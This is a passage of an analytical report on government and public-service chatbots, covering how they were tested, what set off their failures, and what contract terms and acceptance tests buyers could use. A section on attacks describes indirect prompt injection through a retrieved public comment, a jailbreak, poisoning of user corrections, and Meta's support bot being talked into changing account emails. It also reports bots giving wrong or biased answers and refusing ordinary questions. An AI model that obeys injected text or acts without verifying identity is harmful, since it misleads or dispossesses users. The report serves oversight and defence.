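After several rounds of testing, the team cut the list to 15 core questions for continuing checks, although the short version that Court Leader posted has 16. The obvious reason to shorten it is to save staff time. If it takes five minutes to ask a question, record the reply and judge it, a round takes more than seven hours with the long list and 80 minutes with the 16-question version. A small court could run the short list after every change to the bot.

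The short list keeps the most common subjects, such as what to do first, which bills to pay and how to transfer Native stock. It omits the questions about fishing permits, violence and legal representation, so it would not reveal whether an update had changed how the bot responds to somebody whose husband hits her. A perfect score would also be weak evidence of accuracy in general. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample of what people ask, a bot that gets one question in six wrong would have about a 5% chance of answering all of them correctly.

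The Alaska Court System released AVA in January 2026 with narrow limits. Its question-and-answer page about the bot, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, says the bot can't give legal advice, predict what will happen in a case or review documents. Users must agree to conditions before they start, and each answer links to the pages it relied on. The court keeps transcripts to improve the bot and may invite outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. Such an audit would be more useful than further rounds of testing with the same questions.

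### Who decided that the bots were good enough

The Government Digital Service decided for itself whether GOV.UK Chat was ready for release. DSIT's record lists the service's director of products and services as the senior official responsible. The team judged the 2023 version not accurate enough and the 2026 version ready at 90% accuracy, but it doesn't appear to have published a pass mark before either decision. Alaska's courts also decided for themselves, based on their team's view of each answer.

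In Britain, tax specialists from outside the team scored answers, and the AI Security Institute looked for security flaws. But an operator that chooses its threshold only after seeing the score can justify almost any result. Utah avoided this by setting the threshold in advance for Legion Health, whose AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 renewals.

The right threshold depends on what happens when the bot is wrong. A parent who gets an incomplete answer about childcare will probably find the missing part while applying, but someone who gives away a house because of a wrong answer may be unable to undo it. An average over all topics gives these errors equal weight, so a separate threshold for tax would have been more useful than a single figure.

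Alaska had an easier job in one respect, because probate in one state is a small enough subject that 89 questions cover much of it and a court employee could read every page behind the answers. No list of that length could cover much of gov.uk.

### The cost of waiting

GOV.UK Chat took 32 months to go from prototype to general release in the app. Meanwhile, people it might have helped had to search the website or wait on the phone. British government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to LITRG, so a bot that made even 1% of them unnecessary would save more than 1,000 calls a day. Some people in the pilots said the bot had saved them a call, but the team hasn't published an estimate of how many.

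The official pages were still available during the delay, though, which limited the loss. According to DSIT's record, users found the bot faster and easier than browsing gov.uk alone, but only comparable to the site's ordinary search box. The delay therefore mattered little to people comfortable with a search box. It mattered more to people who don't know the official name of what they need, or who need material from several pages at once, which is where users thought the bot did better. In Alaska, bereaved people without a lawyer still had the court's self-help pages, but they had to navigate them on their own.

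Marking answers takes a significant but not enormous amount of staff time. At five minutes per answer, marking the 2,422 answers that the British team reviewed in its last two pilots would take one person about 200 hours, or between five and six weeks. The engineers, interviews and security tests must have cost far more.

The strongest argument for releasing a bot earlier is that people don't wait for the government before they ask an AI. The Government Digital Service cites figures from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that three-quarters of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found that consumer models answered most questions about government services accurately but got some badly wrong. The models also tended to surround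 the answer with unrelated detail that made it hard to find, and they became less accurate when the researchers made them answer more briefly.

Delaying a bot's release does harm if people use something worse than the unfinished bot in the meantime. At the team's earliest accuracy score of 76%, GOV.UK Chat would have given 24,000 inaccurate answers to 100,000 questions. If people had instead asked a consumer chatbot that was right 85% of the time (an invented figure), they would have got 15,000 inaccurate answers, so the delay would have spared them 9,000. If the consumer chatbot had been right only 70% of the time, they would have got 30,000, and the delay would have done harm.

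The British team says its bot now scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it gives no figures for those assistants. If that is true, each further month without the bot on the main website leaves people using a worse source than they could be. An operator could track this with little extra work by putting its test questions to two or three consumer chatbots each time it tests its own.

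Staged release also makes a delay in full release less harmful, since the people in each pilot get some help while testing continues. More than 10,000 people used GOV.UK Chat during the web pilot. They first went through an introduction that explained the risk of wrong answers, and the team watched for errors and investigated them.

### How much of the improvement came from testing

Comparing New York's bot with Britain's can't establish that two more years of testing made the difference, because there are only two cases and there are other explanations. The British team credits part of the rise from 76% to 90% to better language models. It moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then to Claude Sonnet 4, and an operator that had done nothing in those years could have bought the same models at the end. The published scores don't separate what the models contributed from what the team did.

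Operators who publish their faults are probably more careful in other ways too. They may write better web pages, or have managers who are willing to miss a deadline. The absence of a scandal is also poor evidence of safety. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the sister's house was as wrong as New York's answer about cash, and a taxpayer who believed it may not discover the mistake until the tax authority writes to them.

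The length of testing may also matter less than its content, since a short list of ordinary questions would have exposed New York's worst errors. Finding out what months of further testing add would require comparing many similar services, ideally with randomly chosen release dates, and marking their answers in the same way.

A good test result can go out of date, as Tessa's did when the vendor changed the software. GOV.UK Chat could have the same problem, because the team built it to switch to new models as they appear. The 90% figure applies only to the versions the team tested, so each new model needs its own score. A short, fixed list of questions such as Alaska's is most useful for this retesting, provided someone runs it after every change and adds questions that the bot has answered wrongly for real users.

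## Ordinary users, testers, attackers and operators: who set off the failures

When a chatbot's bad answer becomes public, its operator has a motive to blame whoever asked the question. NEDA spoke of "bad actors" trying to trick Tessa, and a deputy mayor of New York complained that many of the reporters' questions had nothing to do with small businesses. To judge such claims, it helps to separate five things that can set off a failure:

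- Someone asks in good faith what the service invites people to ask.
- A tester asks the same kind of question to check the answer.
- Someone asks a joking or provocative question but does not try to get around the operator's rules.
- Someone deliberately manipulates the bot, with a jailbreak or another trick.
- The vendor or operator changes the software, its instructions or its source pages.

A tester who copies a good-faith user's question differs from that user only in motive. When a vendor or operator changes the bot, the change usually combines with one of the other triggers, because it creates a fault that somebody's question then exposes.

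### Three cases outside North America

On 2 April 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) released SARAH, a generative chatbot with an animated face that talks about healthy living in eight languages. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021 (Nix, 2024, *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*). SARAH said that lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, was still in clinical trials, although US regulators had approved it in January 2023. The WHO had programmed SARAH not to discuss specific drugs, so this guardrail had already failed when the out-of-date model gave the wrong answer.

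Politico's *The WHO's broken bot* (2024) describes hours of testing in which SARAH often contradicted itself. When reporters mentioned chest pain, it offered to find local health care providers, then returned to the benefits of quitting tobacco, and finally said it couldn't give contact details. When they asked about suicide, it tended to give the number of a US helpline, which is little use to the roughly 96% of people who live outside the US. The answers improved the longer the reporters used the bot, so someone who asked only one question may have fared worse.

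The WHO had warned that the bot's answers might be inaccurate. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes a further disclaimer from the WHO's website that "WHO takes no responsibility for any conversation content" created by the AI. Health Action International, a Dutch advocacy group, asked the WHO to take the bot down.

Singapore's virtual assistant, Ask Jamie, ran on 70 government websites, and each agency had its own version. In February 2020 Smart Nation Singapore (2020), the government's digital programme, included it in a factsheet on technology for responding to Covid-19. In October 2021 a visitor to the Ministry of Health's website asked it about Covid-19 and got advice on safe sex. *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions* (How, 2021) reports that the visitor's screenshot collected about 3,200 upvotes on Reddit and that similar screenshots circulated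 on WhatsApp.

Malay Mail (2021) quotes a message from someone whose daughter had tested positive. The bot replied by recommending condoms or abstinence for the whole of "your female partner's pregnancy". When someone asked where to get a rapid test, it told them where to get the polio vaccine. The ministry disabled the bot on 4 October for a "thorough system check", while other agencies kept their bots running.

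Both replies may have been correct answers to other questions. The pregnancy advice reads like an answer about Zika, a virus that can harm a foetus, that the software matched to the wrong question. Mismatching of this kind is the typical fault of a rule-based chatbot. The ministry did not explain in its statement whether a recent change had caused it.

Austria's public job service, the AMS, launched a generative chatbot for careers information, the Berufsinfomat, on 3 January 2024. Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits (2024) report in *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*, a set of parliamentary questions to the labour minister, that people were sharing its absurd answers on social media within hours. Some of the questions people asked it were plainly jokes. Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff and Loacker (2024), in *Berufsinfomat*, another parliamentary inquiry, mention its answers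 about the salaries of nose-pickers.

More seriously, the bot gave different suggestions to men and women who described the same background. In a speech published by the Austrian Parliament, a member of the upper house said that the bot suggested philosophy or design to a young woman and technology to a man. It also suggested creative work to a man who had told it only that he was gay.

The job service knew before launch that the bot had gender-related faults. Kocher (2024), the minister, told parliament that the service's department for women's employment had reported them in December 2023, and that some remained when the bot went public. During the same round of testing, the project team let the bot use more of the model's general knowledge so that it could answer questions outside its field. Two years later Mader, in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige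 Antwort*, an interview with the service's head of careers information, traced the stereotypes to that general knowledge. If he is right, the team's change probably made the stereotypes more likely, and perhaps the nose-picker salaries too.

### Where each case belongs

The table sorts the cases by what set off the failure. "Ordinary" describes the question, whoever asked it.

| Case | What set off the failure | Who exposed it | How firm the placement is |
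|---|---|---|---|
| New York's business bot | Ordinary questions from testers | Journalists, later city auditors | Firm |
| Tessa, October 2022 | Apparently an ordinary question | The head of another charity | Doubtful: the vendor and researchers disagree about who wrote the reply |
| Tessa, May 2023 | A vendor's software change, then ordinary questions from testers | A consultant and a psychologist | Fairly firm: NEDA blamed "bad actors" but gave no example |
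| Charlie, rule-based version | Ordinary questions from testers | The Auditor General | Fairly firm: the questions are unpublished |
| Doctronic's public chatbot | A jailbreak | A security company | Firm |
| Utah's renewal bot | Ordinary requests from patients | Reviewing doctors | Doubtful: a doctor's query does not always mean the bot was wrong |
| Realfood.gov | Ordinary and joking questions from testers | Journalists | Doubtful: the protein answer was defensible |
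| America.gov's refusals | Ordinary questions from testers, perhaps after an operator's change | Journalists | Doubtful: the cause is unproven |
| GOV.UK Chat | Ordinary questions from testers | A tax charity and a consumer organisation | Firm |
| Alaska's probate assistant | Ordinary questions from the court's testers before release | The court | Doubtful: the bot's replies are unpublished |
| SARAH | Ordinary questions from testers | Journalists | Firm |
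| Ask Jamie | An ordinary question, possibly in good faith | A visitor to the website | Doubtful: the visitor's motive and any recent change are unknown |
| Berufsinfomat | Ordinary and joking questions | People on social media, after staff had warned of faults | Doubtful: motives were mixed |

Only the failure of Doctronic's public chatbot required a jailbreak. Ordinary questions or requests set off all the others, so better protection against attackers would not have prevented them.

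Joke questions, such as what a nose-picker earns, are weaker evidence because no jobseeker needs the answer, but an operator shouldn't dismiss them. A bot that invents a salary for a job that doesn't exist might also invent one for a real job that is missing from its sources, and a jobseeker would have no reason to doubt that figure.

Utah's renewal bot is the only case where we know that ordinary users set off the possible errors, because doctors reviewed real patients' renewals. In the other cases, almost everything known about wrong answers comes from people who were looking for them.

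### How many people a fault reaches

Suppose a public chatbot gets 100,000 questions a month, all in good faith, and answers 10% of them wrongly. Then

100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000

wrong answers a month reach people who wanted help, without any attacker being involved.

Attacks change the total very little. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, roughly one message in 50 was an attempted jailbreak. Suppose the same is true here and one attempt in 20 succeeds, a much worse result than the British team reported. Each month there would be

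- 9,800 wrong answers to ordinary questions (98,000 × 0.10)
- 100 successful jailbreaks (2,000 × 0.05).

An operator that cut its bot's error rate from 10% to 9% would prevent 980 wrong answers, nearly ten times the number of jailbreaks it could prevent by making the bot impossible to attack. Not every wrong answer does damage, because some people notice the mistake and others never act on it. If 5% of the 9,800 wrong answers cost someone money or a missed deadline, about 490 people would be harmed each month. Each successful jailbreak would have to harm about five other people to do as much damage.

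Austria's Berufsinfomat had received 159,000 questions by the end of January 2024, and 94% of them concerned the job service's work, according to a second parliamentary answer from Kocher (2024). Even if all the others were jokes or attacks, they made up only about 6% of the total.

A relevant question may still come from a tester, since anyone checking the bot for sexism would ask about jobs. The minister's two answers suggest that many early users were just curious. The bot had received about 140,000 questions by 20 January, or nearly 8,000 a day, but only about 1,700 a day for the rest of the month. An operator that wants to know how people normally use its bot should therefore not rely on the first few weeks.

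Publicity is a poor guide to how many people a fault reaches. Juno News' *CRA billed taxpayers over $18 million for AI chatbot* (2025) gives the Canada Revenue Agency's count of more than seven million conversations with Charlie and 18 million questions, or about 250,000 questions a month since 2020. New York's much better-known bot received about 1,100 a month in the summer of 2025, although it may have been busier before the scandal. If both had the same error rate, Charlie would have given more than 200 wrong answers for every one from New York's bot.

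At a 10% error rate, Charlie would have answered 1.8 million of its 18 million questions wrongly. The agency's own accuracy figure seems to imply a 30% error rate, which would mean 5.4 million wrong answers. Both totals are probably too high because some of the questions were chit-chat.

### When an attack harms someone else

A jailbreak often affects only the person who performs it. The manipulative text stays in one conversation, and the next user starts a new one with the operator's original instructions. The attacker may post a screenshot that embarrasses a city, but a shopkeeper who asks about cash an hour later gets the same answer as before. A jailbreak can affect other people when the attacker changes something their conversations depend on, or when the bot can do more than write text.

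Shared records are one way the effect can spread. If a patient gives Doctronic's chatbot a false history and the bot puts it into a medical summary, it could affect a doctor's decision. Saved answers could also spread the effect. America.gov may reuse an answer for up to two hours, which is safe if the software reuses it only for people who have had the same conversation. But if software ignored the earlier conversation and saved a manipulated reply under an ordinary question, the next person to ask that question would get the manipulated reply. There is no evidence that America.gov has this fault.

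Users could also corrupt the answers of a bot that learns from them. When the Canada Revenue Agency launched Charlie, it told people that their questions would help the bot "become more knowledgeable and interactive". If software automatically adopts users' corrections, a small group could change an answer for everybody by submitting the same false correction many times. Human review makes this harder. Mader says the Austrian job service holds monthly meetings on its bot's content and examines negative feedback without using AI.

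An attacker could also reach all of a bot's users by tampering with a source page. Suppose a city's bot searches pages that include public comments. An attacker posts a comment saying that shops may now refuse cash, or one instructing the model to give that answer. When a shopkeeper asks about cash, the bot retrieves the comment and treats it as official information. The shopkeeper has done nothing unusual and can't see the comment in the chat window. One such comment can keep producing the false answer until someone removes it and updates the bot's stored copy. Operators can reduce this risk by excluding comments and uploaded documents from the collection, but an attacker who breaks into an official website could still alter a page the bot uses.

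The clearest recent attack that hurt other people involved a private company's bot that could take actions. In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, describes how hackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They used a VPN, which disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the bot to change the account's email address to their own. This let them pass the account's security check.

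*Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the hackers got into Barack Obama's account, among others. Telegram messages that 404 Media reviewed suggested that the weakness had existed for months.

Victims could lose their accounts without using the chatbot or even knowing that it existed. The hackers may not have needed a jailbreak. If Meta let the bot change email addresses without reliably checking who was asking, an ordinary request was enough. Since a model may not follow its system prompt, it's safer for ordinary software to confirm the user's identity before carrying out any change through the chatbot.

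GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, describes a design closer to this. Ask Jamie could help people check whether they needed to file taxes, but sent them to log in with Singpass, the national digital identity, before they went any further. Someone who fooled the chatbot would still have had to log in, whereas Meta's bot could change one of the details its login relied on.

Nobody has publicly reported a similar attack on any of the public-service bots in the table. Most of them could only provide information, so there was less to steal. America.gov will lose that protection when it starts handling applications and renewals, as planned, and its operator will need to test whether one person can use the bot to change another person's records.

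### Which failures become public

People share answers that are obviously absurd. A parent who asked about a child's positive Covid test and got advice about condoms from Ask Jamie would have seen the mistake at once and looked elsewhere. If the bot had instead given the wrong number of isolation days, the parent might have followed the advice, and nobody would have posted it on Reddit.

Public posts can give a badly distorted picture of a bot's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a bot gives 10,000 wrong answers in a month, of which 500 are absurd and 9,500 are plausible. People post one in 50 of the absurd answers but only one in 5,000 of the plausible ones, because they rarely recognise those as wrong. About ten absurd answers and two plausible ones then become public. Anyone who judged the bot by these posts would think that five in six of its errors were absurd, when the true share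 is one in 20.

Biased answers are particularly hard for an individual to notice. A woman whom the Berufsinfomat steered towards the humanities would have seen a reasonable list of careers. To find the bias, someone had to ask again as a man and compare the lists. Testers did this, but most jobseekers had no reason to. Mader said that errors in general may not look like errors at first sight. His service's review of negative feedback will miss such answers unless somebody else catches them.

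Published examples can also make a bot look worse than it is. A tester may ask 100 questions and publish the five worst replies. Someone can crop a screenshot to hide an earlier message that told the bot to be ridiculous. Operators are therefore right to check a complaint before accepting it, but denying one before checking is dangerous, as NEDA did when it first responded to Maxwell by calling her account a lie.

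An operator can avoid much of this bias by examining its own logs. After the criticism in Austria, the job service's team searched the Berufsinfomat's 140,000 questions for words related to gender and found about 5,000 where the answer might have been biased. The team assembled about 1,000 test questions and used them to develop a tool that recognises when a question needs special handling. The software then rewrites these questions in neutral terms before searching for information.

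The team checked the repair with 100 to 200 random questions from the gender set, and as many from the full log to see whether the tool was interfering where it shouldn't. Kocher gave parliament no before-and-after error rates, so it is unclear how well the change worked. But the method covered questions from people who never complained, and the service could use it without storing their identities.

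A keyword search finds questions that mention gender, but it can miss conversations in which a bot infers gender from a name or a grammatical ending. A random sample of complete conversations would help find problems that nobody had thought to search for.

### What incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, has entries on SARAH and Charlie. These collections are useful for finding cases and establishing that a certain kind of failure has occurred. For example, a court planning a chatbot could search past incidents for questions to include in its own tests.

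A database entry is only as reliable as the reports behind it, though. The SARAH entry links only to a Politico report, and the Charlie entry only to a Juno News article. The Juno News article states that Charlie was accurate about 44% of the time in the Auditor General's test, then quotes her finding of 2 correct answers out of 6. No score out of six comes to 44%, so anyone who copied the percentage from the database would repeat the mistake.

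The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news reports. OECD's *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* labels the state's pilot an "AI incident" and lists the harm as physical injury, but it identifies no injured patient and relies on doctors' concerns about what might happen. OECD's *WHO's AI Chatbot SARAH Spreads Health Misinformation Due to Inaccurate Responses* (2024) makes a more cautious claim, that SARAH's errors could plausibly cause harm. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views. A researcher who used its labels to count injuries would include at least one for which the entry gives no evidence.

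Even perfectly accurate entries couldn't show how often chatbots fail, because databases generally record errors but not the total number of questions. Charlie's 18 million questions led to one entry, and a bot that answered a few thousand could have one too. Entries may also increase because there are more bots or more journalists testing them, even if the bots aren't getting worse.

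## Buying and supervising a public chatbot

Ordinary questions triggered nearly all of these failures, so the operators could have found most of the faults by asking such questions first. They had chances to do so from when they decided they wanted a bot until they switched it off. For each stage, the table lists a control that was missing in one of the earlier cases. An acceptance test is a test that a product must pass before the buyer accepts it.

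| Stage | Missing control | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of need | A list of subjects the bot must cover and subjects it must decline | New York's business bot, which gave wrong answers about housing law |
| Contract | A score the bot must reach before doctors check it less closely | Doctronic's agreement with Utah |
| Acceptance test | Everyday questions, marked by someone who knows the rules | New York's bot, which got cash and tips wrong |
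| Launch | An official who can delay release until staff fix known faults | Austria's Berufsinfomat, released with gender-related faults that staff had reported |
| Monitoring | Regular marking of a random sample of real answers | Canada's Charlie, whose accuracy in live use the agency said it could not determine precisely |
| Vendor updates | Notice and a new test before a change goes live | Tessa, which gained a generative feature that NEDA said it knew nothing about |
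| Complaints | Someone who investigates a report before closing it | Doctronic, which closed Mindgard's tickets while the flaws remained |
| Closure | Corrections for people who got wrong answers | New York's bot, whose closing notice corrected nothing |

Most of these controls cost little, but each depends on the ones before it. An operator that never wrote down what its bot was for will struggle to write test questions. Without a test score from before an update, the operator can't tell whether the update made the bot worse. Auditors later face the same lack of records, as New York's Comptroller did with the city's one-page summary of its 2023 test.

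### Los Angeles buys a chatbot called Ed

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, lacked several of these controls. In 2023 its board approved a contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, for a chatbot called Ed, which appeared on screen as an animated sun. Unlike the other bots in this account, Ed was meant to answer from personal records, so that a parent could ask for a child's maths grade.

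Alberto Carvalho, the district's superintendent, promised much more than that. He said Ed would speak 100 languages, improve attendance and turn the district into "540,000 'schools of one'". A tester can check whether a bot reports the right maths grade, but not whether it has delivered "absolute personalization". *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports advice from specialists that education tools often work best on narrowly defined problems, and that districts should distrust any company that claims its AI can do everything.

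AllHere's main product until then had been a text-messaging service that nudged families about absences. Michael Feldstein, an education-technology analyst, saw no evidence that the company had experience connecting a school system's many databases, which he called "the well-known hard part of edtech". In EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), he guessed that the job as announced could cost ten times what AllHere was being paid. If he was roughly right, the buyer should have asked why the price was so low.

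It is still unclear how the district assessed AllHere's qualifications. Carvalho has said that the company won the contract through legally required bidding and that he had no role in the choice. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) describes a calendar invitation for an "AllHere Meeting" at district headquarters in January 2023, five months before the board's vote. Debra Kerr, an AllHere consultant and longtime friend of Carvalho's, sent it to the company's founder and several district officials.

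The invitation doesn't prove that the meeting took place or that anyone broke a rule. Buyers often talk to vendors before asking for bids. The officials Keierleber and Moore name worked in communications, marketing, partnerships and fundraising. If the guest list was complete, nobody invited had the job of evaluating software. The 74, the education news site that obtained the invitation, asked the district in September 2024 for the competing bids and its evaluation of AllHere. A paralegal replied seventeen months later, asking whether the site still wanted the records.

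### What the district paid for

The district paid AllHere $3 million of the $6.2 million contract. Education Week (2024) gives the term as five years, so AllHere received nearly half the money in about the first year. Paying early isn't improper in itself, because building a bot costs more than running it. District officials said all the payments were for work performed. Keierleber and Moore found this hard to confirm, partly because the district had been slow to release the invoices.

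Carvalho unveiled Ed on 20 March 2024, with California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles present. He said it would be available "immediately" to 55,000 students in 101 schools, and districtwide by the autumn. The district later said the trial involved a sample of students and parents at each of a small number of schools. In July the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force to tell him* (2024) reported that it was hard to find anyone who had used any part of the system since the launch. Carvalho maintained that the product worked.

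So few people used Ed that almost nothing is known about how accurate it was. The district paid $3 million for it, and if those payments had depended on a published test, the district would at least have had a score.

### The privacy warnings

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. He then warned the school district, its inspector general and state education officials that Ed mishandled students' data. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that none had replied by the end of June.

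Whiteley made several allegations:

- Ed put personal information into every prompt it sent to the language model, even when the question did not require it.
- It included information about every child in a household, so a question about one son's timetable also exposed his siblings' records.
- It shared prompts with other companies that had no need of them, and some of those companies logged the data.
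- Seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Canada.

Whiteley's former employer denied the allegations, according to Carvalho. Whiteley had worked on the system and showed The 74 some of its source code, which makes his account more credible. But he had also lost his job at the company, and described his treatment there as abusive. He told the Los Angeles Times that he knew of no breach that had exposed anyone's data.

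In one of his examples, a user who typed "Hello" got a reply containing the student's grades and progress towards graduation. The official-information bots used retrieval to find a government page, but Ed used it to fetch a child's file, apparently before working out whether the question called for one. An official needed no technical knowledge to see that answering a greeting doesn't require a child's grades, and could have confirmed or refuted the allegation in minutes by typing "Hello" and asking to see the full prompt behind the reply.

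The contract required AllHere to follow the district's information security policies, and a district spokesperson said the company could not store student data outside the country without written consent. But Whiteley was mainly talking about processing. A vendor could argue that a server in Sweden stores nothing if it answers a question without keeping the data. A better clause would cover storing, processing and logging, and let the district inspect all three.

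The inspector general's investigators interviewed Whiteley on 2 July, the day after The 74 published his account. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reports his impression that they were surprised by how badly the company had handled the data. The inspector general's reports to the board for 2024 and 2025 don't mention AllHere, according to Keierleber and Moore, and no public finding has settled whether Whiteley was right.

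### The collapse of AllHere

On 14 June 2024, AllHere announced that it had furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees because of its finances. The district later said it had switched Ed off the same day, but in late June a spokesperson was still saying the service would continue for students and families. The 74 asked for documents showing the shutdown date but received none. The district said it would restore the chatbot only with human oversight in place.

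The contract made Ed the district's property and promised the district a 2% royalty if other districts used the tool. But owning the software was little use once the people who understood it had left. Whiteley thought starting again might be more efficient than repairing it.

AllHere had also sold a chatbot to Miami-Dade County's schools, which Carvalho ran before he moved to Los Angeles. Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy* reports that Miami-Dade had paid about $1.6 million of a three-year, $1.8 million contract when the company failed two years in. More than 3,000 people had been using the bot, and the school system could no longer contact them. It had to throw away its marketing materials and remove the chat option from its app. After a hearing, it barred AllHere from future contracts.

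In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, AllHere's founder and former chief executive, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors allege in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that she told potential investors AllHere's 2020 revenue was about $3.7 million, when it was about $11,000. They also say she falsely claimed New York City's education department and Atlanta's public schools as customers, and obtained nearly $10 million.

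Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty. In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*. The parties postponed court conferences three times that year, most recently in September. As of March 2026, Keierleber and Moore had found nothing further in the file.

The alleged victims are investors, not school districts, and the charges don't concern how well Ed worked, but they are relevant to how much a buyer can learn by vetting a vendor. If the prosecutors are right, investors or a district could have exposed the false customer list by calling New York or Atlanta. But professional investors apparently missed the deception for years, and prosecutors say the investors and an outside accountant discovered it by accident. A school district's purchasing office might well have missed it too. Paying for completed stages and holding back some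 of the money protects a buyer even when vetting fails.

### The investigation reaches the superintendent

In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of independent experts, which he expected to finish in about three months. Nineteen months later, the district had published no findings. A review of bidding and oversight would have helped other districts as well as his own. Los Angeles had more reason than most to conduct one, because an FBI investigation, which ended without charges, had examined how it awarded contracts for a large iPad purchase announced in 2013.

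On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office, along with Kerr's home in Florida. Blume, Winton and Mejia (2026), in *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office*, report that people who had reviewed the search warrant confirmed it related to AllHere. The court had not released the warrant or its supporting affidavit. The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the search, and he resigned on 21 June. He denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, and had not charged Kerr as of March.

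In September 2026 the district barred all students from using generative AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviewed its safeguards. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a course in digital citizenship. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that a new committee on generative AI first met on 2 September, more than two years after Carvalho promised his task force.

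### Terms that would have helped

The district had respectable privacy terms and full ownership of its chatbot, but it apparently had no routine way to check whether the vendor followed those terms. Other agreements already include some of the terms a better contract needs, and an agency can adopt them without waiting for binding purchasing rules.

The vendor should give notice, say 30 days, before it changes the model, the system prompt, the retrieval software or the kinds of answer the bot can give. The change should go live only after the bot passes its test again, though urgent security fixes could go live first and be tested within days. The definition of a change matters most, because Cass maintained that its contract with NEDA covered the upgrade that let Tessa compose its own answers. A clause that lists a switch from prewritten to generated answers as a change would prevent that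 dispute.

**Logs.** Monthly totals like those Doctronic sends Utah are useful, but an operator that sees only the vendor's summary depends on the vendor to recognise its own mistakes. The operator should be able to read a random sample of whole conversations, with names removed, along with the pages or records the software retrieved for each. In Los Angeles, the operator would also have needed to know which companies and countries each request passed through. Old conversations can leak, so the contract should set a date for deleting them.

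**Accuracy.** Utah set Legion Health's thresholds in advance. A city buying a chatbot for its website should likewise agree with the vendor on the pass mark and the question set before either sees a result, and the contract should tie part of the payment to that result.

One named official, with a deputy, should be able to take the bot offline without asking the vendor or waiting for a meeting. This is simplest if the operator controls the web page where the bot appears. The official should test this before launch and record the time whenever anyone takes the bot offline. With such a record, the Los Angeles school district could have shown when it turned Ed off.

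The operator should keep its own copy of the software, the instructions and the list of subscribed users in case the vendor fails. Miami-Dade could not reach 3,000 people because the vendor controlled its only means of contacting them. A copy of the software won't keep the service running by itself, but a replacement company can start from it.

### An acceptance test with 385 questions

Suppose a city is buying a bot for small businesses and expects it to answer about 90% of questions accurately. It wants to measure the true figure to within three percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of questions needed is

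n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the expected accuracy and 1.96 is the multiplier that goes with 95% confidence. With the city's numbers,

n = 3.8416 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² = 384.2,

which rounds up to 385. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take about four times as many questions, or 1,537.

A new bot has no logs to sample, but the city can draw questions from its telephone line, emails and website searches, and should keep the original wording and misspellings. The vendor must not see these questions beforehand; in Alaska, LawDroid did see them. The vendor could practise on a second, open set.

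Marking takes about 32 hours at five minutes an answer, which is most of a working week for one person. The marker should know the rules, and a colleague should independently mark 50 of the same answers to see whether the two markers agree.

The city also has to set a pass mark. If the mark is 347 correct answers, just over 90%, a bot whose true accuracy is only 88% will pass about one time in nine. To be confident that a bot's true accuracy is above 90%, the city should require at least 357 correct answers, or 92.7%. A bot that is right exactly 90% of the time would then pass only about one time in 25, and one that is right 95% of the time would nearly always pass. But a bot with a true accuracy of 92% would fail about two times in three, so its vendor may reasonably ask for a longer test.

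The city should set a separate limit on how often the bot may refuse to answer. If the bot answers 88% of suitable questions, as GOV.UK Chat did in its app pilot, the city has to ask 438 to get 385 answers. The city should also keep a short list of questions that the bot must never get wrong, such as whether an employer may keep workers' tips or fire someone for reporting harassment.

The city can reuse the same 385 questions whenever the vendor changes something. Suppose the bot got 350 right before an update and 338 afterwards, a fall of about three percentage points. Two separate samples of this size often differ by that much by chance. Because the questions are the same, though, the city can use a paired test. Say 20 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the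 city has good reason to send the update back. It should replace some of the questions periodically, because a vendor that sees which ones the bot failed will gradually tune the bot to them.

### When the buyer is small

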